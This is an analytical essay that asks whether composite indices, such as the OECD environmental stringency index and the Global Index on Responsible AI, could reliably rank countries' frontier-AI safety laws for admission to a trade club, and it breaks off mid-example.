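# Whether governance indices can measure the stringency of national AI safety regimes

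## The question: can a score decide whose AI safety rules are strict enough?

Governments have begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and for the companies that build them. These rules differ a good deal from country to country. Several researchers and industry figures have proposed that countries with strict rules trade freely among themselves in AI models, AI services and advanced chips, and withhold these from countries without such rules. Such a group is a club, whose members get market access or some other benefit that outsiders do not.

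A club of this kind needs some way to judge foreign rules. One candidate is a composite index, which combines many separate measurements into a single score, like the scores that rank countries on corruption or press freedom. Such indices already exist for AI, and Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* describes nine of the main measurement efforts. None is presented as a measure of how strict a country's safety rules are for deciding whether to admit it to a club. Whether an index could do that is an open question, mostly about measurement.

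### Why a club would compare foreign rules

A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move the work to a country that requires fewer, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. An article from the United Nations University (UNU) points out that avoiding safety rules can then become a competitive advantage. Governments that anticipate this may keep their own rules lax to help their firms compete. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes this as a race to the bottom.

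It is hard to say how much of this arbitrage actually happens. OpenAI has warned that it will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, though *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is openly sceptical of that warning. At least one government seems to invite it, judging by ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). The nearest thing to a count is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. But the main regulatory barrier was data protection law rather than safety law, and releasing a model late in Europe is not the same as moving a laboratory out of Europe. American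 companies may not even be able to leave the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could easily use existing export controls to stop one from leaving.

The case for a club therefore rests more on the fear that developers will leave than on evidence that they have, and that fear can weaken a rule before anyone moves. Small markets have more reason to worry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, suggests that the UK's limited market could leave it open to regulatory flight, while the EU has a better chance of a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules well outside the EU. A club pools its members' markets, so a developer that left one strict member for a lax outsider would risk its access to all of them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure on countries with similar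 interests to form clubs for roughly this reason, since governments must otherwise choose between arbitrage and a patchwork of incompatible rules. He also expects those clubs to struggle, because the interests differ and the stakes are high.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues' remedy is an International AI Organization, created by states, that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or individual AI projects. It would check whether a country has written the international standards into its statutes and can enforce them reliably. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. One variant makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that wanted to relax them for an outsider would have to change its own law.

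Trager and colleagues sketch a sample standard under which a certified country would have to require three licences: one for developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, one for the firms that train such models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

The scheme has working precedents. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities can oversee airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It does not assess the airlines themselves, but it can bar a country's airlines from operating in the US if the country falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, examines both a country's laws and whether its authorities carry them out, and it puts weak jurisdictions on a black or grey list.

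Others have since proposed variations. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without a certified regime for frontier AI from importing advanced chips, on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He worries about the "compute haven", an AI counterpart to the tax haven. He concedes that large chip importers without an effective regime, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, could resent the arrangement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards, with border measures against uncertified AI agents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes tying chip exports to safety, extending the logic of a rule that the US government withdrew in May 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for a coalition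 of democracies that shares chips internally, denies them to adversaries, and gradually admits other countries prepared to meet its standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the money-laundering blacklist as the sort of enforcement an international AI standard would need.

Existing government coalitions sort their members differently. In August 2026, *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (China Economic Review, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. Under the draft, any signatory that also joined China's rival framework would lose its place in the US-led coalition. Kazakhstan, for example, had joined both. This condition tests allegiance, so a country with no safety rules could meet it.

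Trager and colleagues describe an audit, which takes time, experts and cooperation from the country under review. An index is appealing because it needs less of all three. It also applies the same formula to every country, and a club that published the formula in advance would find it harder to admit an ally whose rules were too weak. These advantages are worth having if the index measures how strict a country's rules are.

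### What stringency is, and what it is not

A country's safety regime is the binding rules, supervising bodies and enforcement through which it controls severe risks from frontier AI. Its stringency is how much it requires or forbids beyond what developers would do anyway, allowing for enforcement. If every frontier developer already tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, a law that requires only those tests adds little for now, however severe its wording. It does, however, stop developers from dropping the tests later.

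Environmental researchers have studied stringency for longer. Hofmann (2017), writing about international environmental rules, defines it as the product of formal tightness and substantive ambition. Tightness covers how legally binding and precise a rule is, and how well it is monitored and enforced. Because the two are multiplied, a rule that entirely lacks either one has zero stringency, however strong the other is.

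Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, warn that the difficulty is conceptual and not just a shortage of data. They name four obstacles: regulation has many dimensions; cause runs both ways between rules and the conditions they address, so heavy pollution may be the reason for a strict law; countries have different mixes of industry; and rules often burden new plants more than old ones, so the age of the capital stock matters. The industrial mix seems an especially difficult problem for AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, so nobody there bears any cost of complying with a frontier safety law, and cost data cannot be used to tell whether such a law is strict or empty.

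Several other qualities are often mistaken for stringency, including readiness to use AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, and its indicators include broadband quality. A country can raise its score substantially without requiring AI developers to do anything.

The number of AI laws a country has passed is easy to count, and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool includes it, but it is a poor measure of strictness. Ten statutes on deepfakes may require less of a frontier developer than a single licensing law. The label "regulation" is also a poor guide to strictness. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes that Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" contained no legally binding requirements, while the EU's AI Act carries financial penalties, and that people who confuse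 the two kinds of regulation may feel safer than they are. Breadth is misleading too, because a statute can cover hiring, medicine, copyright and schools without covering the training of frontier models, even though a much narrower statute can be devoted to it.

The last is safety itself. Results are an unreliable way to judge a regime, because a country that hosts no frontier developer will have no accidents at a frontier laboratory, whatever its law. Harm also crosses borders, so the damage from a badly regulated model may appear in the statistics of a well-regulated country. A club ultimately cares about outcomes, but it has to assess stringency separately because the rules are what a member government controls.

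### How to make a composite index

Indices on any subject are built in much the same way. The makers choose indicators, which are single measured items, such as whether a country has a law requiring incident reports. They then collect evidence and code it as numbers. The AI and Democratic Values Index, for instance, gives 1 point for a yes, 0.5 for a partial yes and 0 for a no on each of twelve questions.

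Coding is unreliable where evidence is missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often do not publish those rules, and coders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* reports that countries with publicly available governance data score markedly higher for institutional maturity on the AGILE Index, a Chinese-led evaluation of AI governance. The Forum takes this as a sign that transparency drives progress, but these countries could equally score higher because coders give credit only for what they can find.

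Next the makers put the indicators on one scale, since no one can add a percentage to a headcount. The usual method is min-max rescaling. If $x$ is a country's raw value, and $x_{min}$ and $x_{max}$ are the lowest and highest values among all the countries in the index, the rescaled value is

$$x' = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{min}}{x_{max} - x_{min}}$$

so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Finally they give each indicator a weight $w$, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average:

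$$S = w_1x'_1 + w_2x'_2 + \dots + w_nx'_n$$

Take two invented countries, and three indicators that a club might plausibly choose.

| Indicator | Range across all countries | Country A | A rescaled | Country B | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on frontier developers | 0 to 8 | 6 | 75 | 2 | 25 |
| Maximum fine, % of turnover | 0 to 6 | 3 | 50 | 3 | 50 |
| Technical staff at the regulator | 0 to 200 | 20 | 10 | 180 | 90 |

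With half the weight on duties and a quarter on each of the others, A scores 52.5 and B scores 47.5. With equal weights, A scores 45 and B scores 55. If the club's pass mark is 50, only A qualifies under the first weights and only B under the second, even though nothing about either country has changed.

Min-max rescaling also makes a country's score depend on what other countries do. Suppose a third country expands its regulator to 400 staff. The top of the range doubles, so B's 180 staff earn 45 points instead of 90. Under equal weights, B's total drops from 55 to 40, and it loses its access because another country hired more staff. A club could avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, but someone would then have to decide how many staff should earn 100 points.

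Averages also let a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another, a property called compensability. If A dismissed all of its regulator's technical staff, it would still score 50 under the first set of weights and keep its rank. Hofmann's definition multiplies instead of adding, so a regime with no enforcement would have no stringency. The choice between adding and multiplying is therefore a claim about what stringency is.

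Equal weights do not avoid the problem of choosing weights either. The 2024 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, as Puerta Pereira describes it, averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into a total, with equal weights at every level. The existence of a national AI strategy is the only indicator in its dimension, which is one of four in its pillar, so it carries a twelfth of the final score. Data protection law shares its dimension with four other indicators and carries a sixtieth. Having a strategy therefore counts five times as much as data protection law, quite possibly without anyone having intended it.

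### Validity, reliability and the law in practice

A score is reliable if two coders who read the same statute arrive at the same number, and if one coder who reads it twice gets the same number both times. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures the concept that people use it to measure. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. For example, anyone can count the pages of a country's AI laws and get the same answer every time, but the page count would be a nearly worthless measure of stringency.

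Reliability is fairly easy to check by having people code the same material independently. Validity is harder to check because there is no true stringency figure to compare the score with. One approach is to compare the score with other measures of stringency. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* does this for the OECD's environmental index and finds fairly high correlations with business perception surveys and other proxies. Another approach is the known-groups test, which checks whether the scores match what experts already know about which cases are alike and which differ. For example, two countries under the same frontier safety law, with the same enforcement, should get similar scores on any index of stringency.

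The gap between law and practice threatens validity in particular. Lawyers distinguish what the legal text provides (de jure) from what happens in practice (de facto). An index tends to rely on legal texts, which are public and fairly easy to code, more than on enforcement, which is neither. The World Economic Forum observes that some countries have strong strategy documents and weak enforcement, and a text-based score would rate those countries too highly. The aviation and money-laundering bodies send assessors to look at practice for this reason.

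Any proposal to admit countries by score therefore needs a score that measures stringency and would still do so once access depended on it. Existing AI indices have hardly been tested on the second condition, because their rankings have few consequences. A government that places 40th instead of 30th gets some bad press. If that difference meant losing a supply of advanced chips, its officials would study the indicator list closely and soon notice which items they could improve without requiring anything more of developers.

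## How the OECD scores the stringency of environmental policy

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes an Environmental Policy Stringency index that compares countries. Enrico Botta and Tomasz Koźluk built it in 2014, in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, and Tobias Kruse and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022, in an update with the same main title. Its makers set out to measure stringency and had decades of data, so the index gives a fair idea of how well such a score can work under good conditions.

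The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies?* (2016) defines stringency as the explicit or implicit cost that policy attaches to environmentally harmful behaviour. A carbon tax is an explicit cost. In *Do environmental policies matter for productivity growth?*, Albrizio, Botta and colleagues (2014) explain that a ban or limit imposes an implicit one, because it in effect puts a prohibitive price on whatever it forbids. They also count subsidies for clean technology, because a firm that keeps polluting gives up the subsidy. This definition is wider than the one that matters to an AI club, which covers what a state requires or forbids. A government that paid AI laboratories to do safety research would be stringent by the OECD's definition even if it required nothing of them.

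### Thirteen instruments on one scale

Kruse and colleagues cover 40 countries for every year from 1990 to 2020. Of these, 34 are OECD members, and the others are Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. For each country and year the index needs 13 numbers, one for each policy instrument.

Six instruments are market-based, which means they work through prices: taxes on carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides, the tax on diesel, the price of a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the share of electricity that must come from renewable sources under a tradable certificate scheme. Four are non-market instruments, which set legal limits. Three of these cap the nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particles that a large, newly built coal-fired power plant may emit, and the fourth caps the sulphur in diesel. The last three support technology: public spending on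 low-carbon energy research as a share of GDP, and the prices that governments guarantee for solar and for wind power, relative to the global cost of producing each.

To put the instruments on one scale, Kruse and colleagues convert each number to a score from 0 to 6. A country that lacks the instrument gets 0. For the rest, they pool every observation of the instrument in force, across all countries and years. They find the 10th percentile, $P_{10}$, which is the value that a tenth of the observations fall below, and the 90th percentile, $P_{90}$. Five equal steps between the two give the cut-offs:

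$$c_j = P_{10} + \frac{j}{5}\,(P_{90} - P_{10}), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

A value up to $c_1$ scores 1, a value between $c_1$ and $c_2$ scores 2, and so on. Anything above $c_5$, which equals $P_{90}$, scores 6. For renewable certificates, $P_{10}$ is 2% and $P_{90}$ is 17%, so the cut-offs are 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17%. A country that requires 12% of its electricity to be renewable therefore scores 4. For emission limits the scale is reversed, since a lower limit is stricter.

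Percentiles have an advantage over min-max rescaling, because one extreme country cannot stretch the whole scale, but they hide differences among the highest values. Kruse and colleagues use the 25th and 75th percentiles for four instruments with very lopsided distributions. For the nitrogen oxide tax, the 75th percentile is $278 a tonne and the 90th is $4,755. If the 90th percentile had set the top of the scale, as it does for other instruments, at least three-quarters of these taxes would have scored 1. With the 75th percentile as the top, taxes of $280 and $4,755 both score 6, although one is 17 times the other.

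### One country's score

Each of the three groups counts for a third of the total score, so that countries aren't penalized for preferring taxes to limits or limits to taxes. Instruments share their group's weight equally, except in the technology group, where research spending gets half and solar and wind get a quarter each. The following example applies the real cut-offs to an invented country.

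| Instrument | The country's policy | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon permit price | $25 a tonne | 3 | 1/18 |
| Renewable certificates | none | 0 | 1/18 |
| Carbon tax | $45 a tonne | 5 | 1/18 |
| Nitrogen oxide tax | $300 a tonne | 6 | 1/18 |
| Sulphur oxide tax | none | 0 | 1/18 |
| Diesel tax | 0.45 of the pre-tax price | 4 | 1/18 |
| Nitrogen oxide limit, new coal plant | 200 mg per cubic metre | 5 | 1/12 |
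| Sulphur oxide limit, new coal plant | 200 mg per cubic metre | 5 | 1/12 |
| Particle limit, new coal plant | 20 mg per cubic metre | 6 | 1/12 |
| Sulphur in diesel | 10 parts per million | 6 | 1/12 |
| Low-carbon energy research | 0.035% of GDP | 3 | 1/6 |
| Solar price support | 1.0 times the global cost | 3 | 1/12 |
| Wind price support | 1.0 times the global cost | 2 | 1/12 |

The market-based group averages 3.0, the limits average 5.5, and the technology group comes to 2.75. The country's score is the mean of the three, 3.75. The OECD averages in 2020 were 1.87, 5.07 and 2.32, which give a score of 3.09. The four limits account for more than half of that score, and three of them concern new coal plants.

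Energy research counts three times as much as the carbon tax because its group contains fewer policies. Suppose the invented country abolished its carbon tax and raised research spending from 0.035% to 0.055% of GDP. It would lose 0.28 points for the tax and gain 0.33 for the research. Its score would rise to 3.81, although few people would say that its environmental policy had become stricter.

The OECD reports that country rankings are fairly robust to different weights. That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know roughly which countries are strict, but less so for a country close to a pass mark. Kruse and colleagues planned to publish the scores for each instrument so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.

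### How well the score agrees with other measures

The OECD checked its index against other, equally imperfect measures. *Measuring environmental policy stringency* (Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini, 2020) did so independently, using 13 indicators for 19 countries from 1995 to 2009. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises.

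| The index compared with | Correlation | Computed by |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum survey of business executives | 0.50 | OECD |
| Industrial energy prices | 0.50 | OECD |
| Another index of climate laws and institutions | 0.45 | OECD |
| World Economic Forum score for commitment to sustainability | 0.58 | Kruse and colleagues |
| Yale index of environmental performance, 2020 | 0.54 | Kruse and colleagues |
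| Carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP | −0.32 | Kruse and colleagues |
| Firms' spending on pollution control, as a share of GDP | 0.35 | Galeotti and colleagues |
| Emissions lower than the industrial mix predicts | 0.28 | Galeotti and colleagues |

All of these correlations have the expected sign, which is some evidence that the index measures what it should. They are respectable by the standards of this literature, but 0.5 is not much agreement for ranking countries. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.5 means that when business executives think country A is stricter than country B, the index puts B ahead about one time in three.

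Galeotti and colleagues found that some countries' ranks change a lot from one measure to another. On their averages, France ranks 11th of 19 on the 2014 version of the OECD index and 2nd on the carbon dioxide version of the emissions measure in the last row. Finland ranks 2nd on the OECD index and 12th on the emissions measure. They conclude that country rankings are not robust to the choice of indicator.

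The disagreement doesn't prove that the OECD index is wrong. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, so its low emissions may be weak evidence of how strict its environmental rules were in those years. But the disagreement does leave a club with no obvious way to settle a complaint from a country that qualifies under one measure but not another.

Galeotti and colleagues also counted how many of the instruments each country had in place, ignoring how strict they were, and this count correlates at 0.73 with the full index. Some agreement is inevitable because both come from the same database, but countries with more instruments do tend to have stricter ones. This result is more encouraging for anyone who, like most makers of AI indices, has only yes-or-no data. Galeotti and colleagues warn that the pattern may not always hold, because a country that performs badly may need more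 instruments than one that already does well.

A good measure should also be largely unrelated to things it is not meant to capture. A separate OECD indicator, based on a questionnaire to governments, measures how much environmental policies burden business through obstacles such as slow permits and barriers to new firms. Its correlation with the stringency index is only 0.22, so a high stringency score is not just a sign of heavy bureaucracy.

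### Whether emissions fall when the score rises

The best evidence for the index comes from Frohm, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental policy stringency and CO2 emissions*. They matched it to emissions from more than 50 sectors in 30 OECD countries between 2000 and 2014, about 22,000 observations. In simplified form, their model for sector $s$ in country $c$ and year $t$ is

$$\ln(\text{CO}_2)_{cs,t} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \left(\beta_k + \theta_k F_{cs}\right) \text{EPS}_{c,t-k} + \text{controls}$$

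where EPS is the country's score and $F$ is the share of fossil fuels in the sector's energy use. The sum over $k$ lets a policy take up to ten years to work, and the $\theta$ terms let it matter more in sectors that burn more fossil fuel. The controls include output, GDP and fixed differences between sectors and countries.

For a sector with typical fossil fuel use, a one-point rise in the score goes with 4% lower emissions after two years and 12% after ten. For sectors in the top tenth of fossil fuel use, the figures are 11% and 19%. For those that use the least, the effect is close to zero. This pattern is more persuasive than a simple correlation, because the effect would be less likely to be concentrated in the sectors that the policies target if the score merely tracked a general trend towards cleaner economies.

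Frohm and colleagues also ran the model separately for each of the three groups of instruments. In sectors with high fossil fuel use, a one-point rise in the market-based score is associated with about 15% lower emissions after ten years, compared with about 6% for a one-point rise in the score for legal limits. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two associations differ. If they do, equal weights misstate how much each kind of policy achieves.

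Because the model removes fixed differences between countries, this study tests whether emissions fall in a country after its own score rises, not whether a country with a score of 4 is stricter than one with a score of 3. A club's admission rule needs the second comparison, for which the evidence is the weaker set of correlations above. A score can track changes within each country but still be a poor guide to which country is stricter, just as badly calibrated thermometers can all show that the day is warming without reliably showing which room is hottest.

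### What the index leaves out

Of the four obstacles that Brunel and Levinson named, the most visible in the OECD's index is that regulation has many dimensions. The index covers air pollution and climate, except in farming, and omits water, waste and biodiversity. Kruse and colleagues explain that water and waste rules are often municipal, and that something like a national water management plan is difficult to turn into a number. The OECD defends this limited coverage by assuming that a country with strict rules for major pollutants and industries will tend to be strict elsewhere.

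That assumption can fail badly for a single country. In the 2020 scores that Frohm and colleagues chart, New Zealand ranks last of 40 countries, behind Brazil, South Africa and Russia. Kruse and colleagues name New Zealand and Brazil as countries where farming produces a relatively large share of emissions, so the index may capture less of their policy. A researcher can note this in a footnote, but a club that used the score to admit members would have to turn New Zealand away or make an exception, and other countries could then get exceptions more easily.

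Kruse and colleagues also acknowledge that the carbon price scores ignore exemptions and the share of a country's emissions that the price covers. A tax of $60 a tonne scores 6 whether it applies to a few factories or the whole economy. None of the 13 instruments measures enforcement either. The OECD lists the gap between legal and actual stringency among the main difficulties in measuring stringency, and notes that enforcement may matter most where institutions are weak. It recommends checking results against other measures, which helps researchers but still leaves enforcement out of the score.

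### Reverse causation, industry and old plants

China and India have middling scores and the highest exposure to fine-particle pollution of the countries in the index. Their governments may have tightened the rules partly because the air was so bad. Such reverse causation would distort an index based on pollution data, because the bad air would lower both countries' scores even if it had led to stricter rules. The OECD index avoids this particular error because it is based on the policies themselves.

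The same problem arises when researchers use the index to explain emissions, since emissions may also influence policy. Frohm and colleagues reply that a country's overall policy is unlikely to respond to emissions in one ordinary sector. When they dropped the largest emitters, which might well influence policy, they found a similar effect of 22% in the sectors with high fossil fuel use. Public opinion could also confound the results. Gatti, Lo and Serranito (2023), in *Unpacking the green box*, estimate that a 10% rise in public concern about the environment raises a European country's score by 2.3%. Concerned citizens may also cut pollution without any law, so some of the apparent effect of policy could come from their actions. When Frohm and colleagues controlled for anything affecting a whole country in a given year, the estimate for high-fossil sectors was again similar, at 25%, but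 much less certain.

The industrial mix matters because a country without heavy industry has low emissions and low compliance costs, whatever its laws. Brunel and Levinson's earlier *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* addressed this with a measure built from emissions data. Galeotti and colleagues compute it by dividing the emissions expected from a country's mix of industries by its actual emissions. The OECD index instead scores what the law would require of a standard plant, which makes countries comparable even if they have very different industries. But it also means that a country that will never build another coal plant can get the top score on three instruments, which make up a quarter of the total weight, for limits that constrain no one.

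The index uses emission limits for new plants only, so a country that is strict with new plants and lenient with old ones looks strict. The OECD covers this problem in a separate indicator of burdens on business, which includes rules that treat new firms more harshly than existing ones.

### A scale that moves

Since the cut-offs come from what countries have done, a score of 6 means that a policy is strict by the standards of 1990 to 2020, but not necessarily strict enough. Any carbon price above $50 a tonne scores 6, whether or not $50 is enough to meet a climate target. Frohm and colleagues calculate that to follow the International Energy Agency's path to net zero emissions, countries would have to tighten policy faster than any has so far. Kruse and colleagues defend their method as a way to put different units on one scale without letting outliers set it. That is a fair defence for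 a tool that compares countries, but a club would want to know whether a country's rules are adequate, which percentiles don't measure.

The score can also change without any change in the law. The price of an EU carbon permit dropped to zero in 2007, at the end of the scheme's pilot phase, and the permit scores fell with it. Kruse and colleagues add that permit prices may decline in a recession, because firms produce and pollute less. An improvement in policy can also look like a loss of stringency in the index. The technology score fell across the OECD after 2011, partly because governments replaced guaranteed prices for renewable power with auctions, which get the same power more cheaply.

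The data also have gaps. Kruse and colleagues found 85% of the values they needed, up to 10% of them by writing to ministries, and filled in the other 15% by rule. If the early years of a tax are missing, for example, they assume it did not yet exist. This is sensible in a research dataset, but if chip supplies depended on the result, ministries would have a reason to be less candid and countries would contest the filled-in values.

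### What the OECD says the index is for

The OECD's 2016 review says to treat the index as a proxy for overall stringency and notes that every available measure is far from ideal. The papers by Botta, Koźluk, Kruse and their colleagues are working papers, and the OECD attaches a notice that such papers should not be reported as its official view or that of its member countries. A club that admitted states by this score would rely on a number that the OECD's member governments have not endorsed.

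None of this rules out using the index in trade policy, and Kruse and colleagues come close to suggesting it. They write that the EU's planned carbon border charge, a levy on imports from countries with weaker climate policy, requires information on how stringency differs between countries. But a border charge can be calculated from carbon prices alone, in euros per tonne, without combining research subsidies and diesel taxes into one score. It can also vary smoothly with the price gap, whereas a club must either admit a country or exclude it.

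In November 2022, the OECD published a broader database of climate actions and policies to monitor what countries do to cut emissions. Kruse and colleagues, writing before it appeared, expected the related index to cover more climate policies than theirs and to help show whether countries deliver on their commitments. Monitoring suits the evidence, since the stringency score has worked best for tracking countries over time. The OECD's page for the stringency index still gives 2020 as the last year of data. Data that old may be adequate for coal plants, but frontier AI has changed greatly since 2020.

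### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The environmental index works as well as it does because its subject is unusually easy to measure. Taxes are set in dollars and emission limits in milligrams, so a tax of $40 a tonne is clearly stricter than one of $20. Some AI rules are also numerical, including maximum fines, deadlines for reporting incidents and the amount of training computation that triggers a duty. But the most important duties, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks found, have no unit for comparing their strictness across countries. Even the numerical rules can be misleading measures of stringency, because a lower computation threshold brings more developers under a law without making its requirements any heavier.

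Kruse and colleagues dropped deposit-and-refund schemes from the OECD's index partly because the data recorded only whether a country had one. Many of the obvious indicators for AI safety law likewise record only whether a country has a given rule.

Many countries also use the same environmental policy instruments. Dozens tax diesel or limit emissions from power plants, and 31 years of data provide plenty of observations for calculating percentiles. Kruse and colleagues removed tradable energy-efficiency certificates because only a few countries had them, and the many zeros could have biased the index. Binding rules for frontier AI developers are still that rare. With five such laws in the world, the 90th percentile would fall between the strictest and the second strictest, and a single amendment could change every country's score. This problem may ease as governments copy one another's laws.

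The standard-plant method would transfer better to AI safety. An index could compare what each country's law would require of a specified developer training a specified model, whether or not the country has frontier laboratories. For countries without laboratories, though, it would have the same weakness as the coal-plant limits.

Outcome data is the hardest part of the OECD's approach to replicate for AI. Frohm and colleagues could test the index because statisticians estimate carbon dioxide emissions for every sector every year. The harms that frontier safety law is meant to prevent are rare and may never have happened, so researchers cannot run a regression on them. Researchers could instead study developers' behavior, such as whether they test more or release later where the law is stricter. GovAI's count of delayed releases is data of this sort, and the main regulatory barrier in that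 count was data protection law.

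## What the responsible AI and AI readiness indices measure

The OECD at least set out to measure stringency. The main AI indices were built for other purposes, so their scores can serve those purposes well and still be of little use to a club. Four indices look like the obvious candidates because each scores many countries and includes something about rules: the Global Index on Responsible AI, the Government AI Readiness Index, the AI and Democratic Values Index, and the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Puerta Pereira classes all four as measures of the demand for AI rather than its supply, whereas a frontier safety law applies to suppliers.

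Suppose a country passes a law requiring every frontier developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to a regulator, and halt a training run if the regulator orders it. The country changes nothing else. If the regulator enforces the law, the country's regime becomes much more stringent, and a good measure of stringency should rise a lot.

| Index | What its makers want to know | Items scored | Where the new law could count |
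|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2024 | What countries do to advance AI that respects human rights | 57 | Mainly one theme of 19, on safety, accuracy and reliability |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 69 | Mainly one pillar of six, on governance |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2025 | How national AI policies compare and progress | 12 | Perhaps a question on independent oversight |
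| IMF AI Preparedness Index | How ready an economy is to adopt AI | Indicators in four areas | Hardly anywhere |

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI turns laws into points

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), covers 138 countries from November 2021 to November 2023. It defines responsible AI as AI designed, deployed and governed in a way that respects human rights and the principles of AI ethics. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on such principles in 2021, but hardly anyone had data on what governments did next. The index was meant to fill that gap and to help track progress on the UN's development goals up to 2030.

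Its 19 themes include children's rights, gender equality, public procurement, competition authorities and the safety of AI systems. Each theme has one indicator for each of the index's three pillars, making 57 indicators in all. The first pillar, government frameworks, covers policies, strategies and guidelines as well as laws and regulations. The second, government actions, covers both steps to carry out a framework and initiatives where no framework exists. The third covers the work of universities, charities and companies.

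A researcher in each country answered 98 questions per theme, or 1,862 in total, and had to support the answers with evidence. Regional partners then checked the work. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes how this Sri Lankan think tank supervised researchers in 15 countries and could approve or reject their questionnaires. The use of local researchers is probably the best thing about the index. They are much more likely than a team working from abroad to find a ministerial circular that exists only in the national language, and they collected evidence in many African, Asian and Caribbean countries where very little had been available.

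Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, in *Strengthening AI governance*, set out the arithmetic. Min-max rescaling puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. A country-specific multiplier, $m$, then shrinks it to allow for how well the country's institutions work. For each pillar, the 19 adjusted indicators are averaged, and the total is

$$S = 0.4\,m_F F + 0.4\,m_A A + 0.2\,m_N N$$

where $F$, $A$ and $N$ are a country's average raw scores for frameworks, actions and non-state actors.

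The new frontier law mainly affects the framework indicator under the theme of safety, accuracy and reliability. Under the formula, the most the country can gain on that indicator, by going from nothing to full marks, is $0.4 \times 100/19$, or 2.1 points out of 100, before the multiplier shrinks the gain. The country would gain as much if its universities, charities and companies went from no activity to full marks on two other themes, such as gender equality and linguistic diversity. A new office to enforce the law could add up to another 2.1 points under government actions, and the law might add a little more under themes such as accountability or impact assessment.

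In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a country about to pass such a law is likely to have published guidelines already, and guidelines count as a framework. Adams and colleagues found that 34 countries had frameworks on AI safety. Under that theme they single out the United Arab Emirates for a set of ethics principles and guidelines, and Ireland for a roadmap on standards. Neither document is a binding law. They give a breakdown for labour protection, where only 7 of 33 frameworks were enforceable laws. The researchers recorded which frameworks were enforceable, so a law may raise a country's score more than guidelines do, but guidelines still raise it.

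None of the 57 indicators is specifically about binding duties on frontier developers. Adams and colleagues left generative AI and other frontier technologies for the second edition. They also say that the index does not measure what AI companies do or the quality of the frameworks it records, and that it uses government actions as a stand-in for quality. So a law that requires independent testing before release could earn similar marks to one that only requires a published safety statement, even though the first is much stricter. The index also counts only national or federal measures as frameworks, so it would leave out American state laws such as California's statute on frontier developers.

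Some points hardly distinguish between countries. International cooperation was the highest-scoring theme, and most of the countries that did well on it cited their adoption of the UNESCO recommendation, which every UNESCO member had adopted. A project meant to encourage cooperation can reasonably record this, but a club that used the scores to assess candidates would be giving them credit for something nearly all of them had already done.

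### What the multiplier does

The multiplier addresses a problem that the OECD's index does not. Adams and colleagues built it from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, corruption, and freedom of expression and association. Kumar and colleagues report that its minimum is 0.25, so every country keeps at least a quarter of its raw score.

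Take two invented countries with identical AI laws, identical government programmes and equally active universities. Both have a raw score of 80 in every pillar. Country A has strong courts and a clean civil service, and its multiplier is 0.95. Country B has neither, and its multiplier is 0.40. (The real multiplier can differ between pillars, but one number per country keeps the example simple.) Their final scores are

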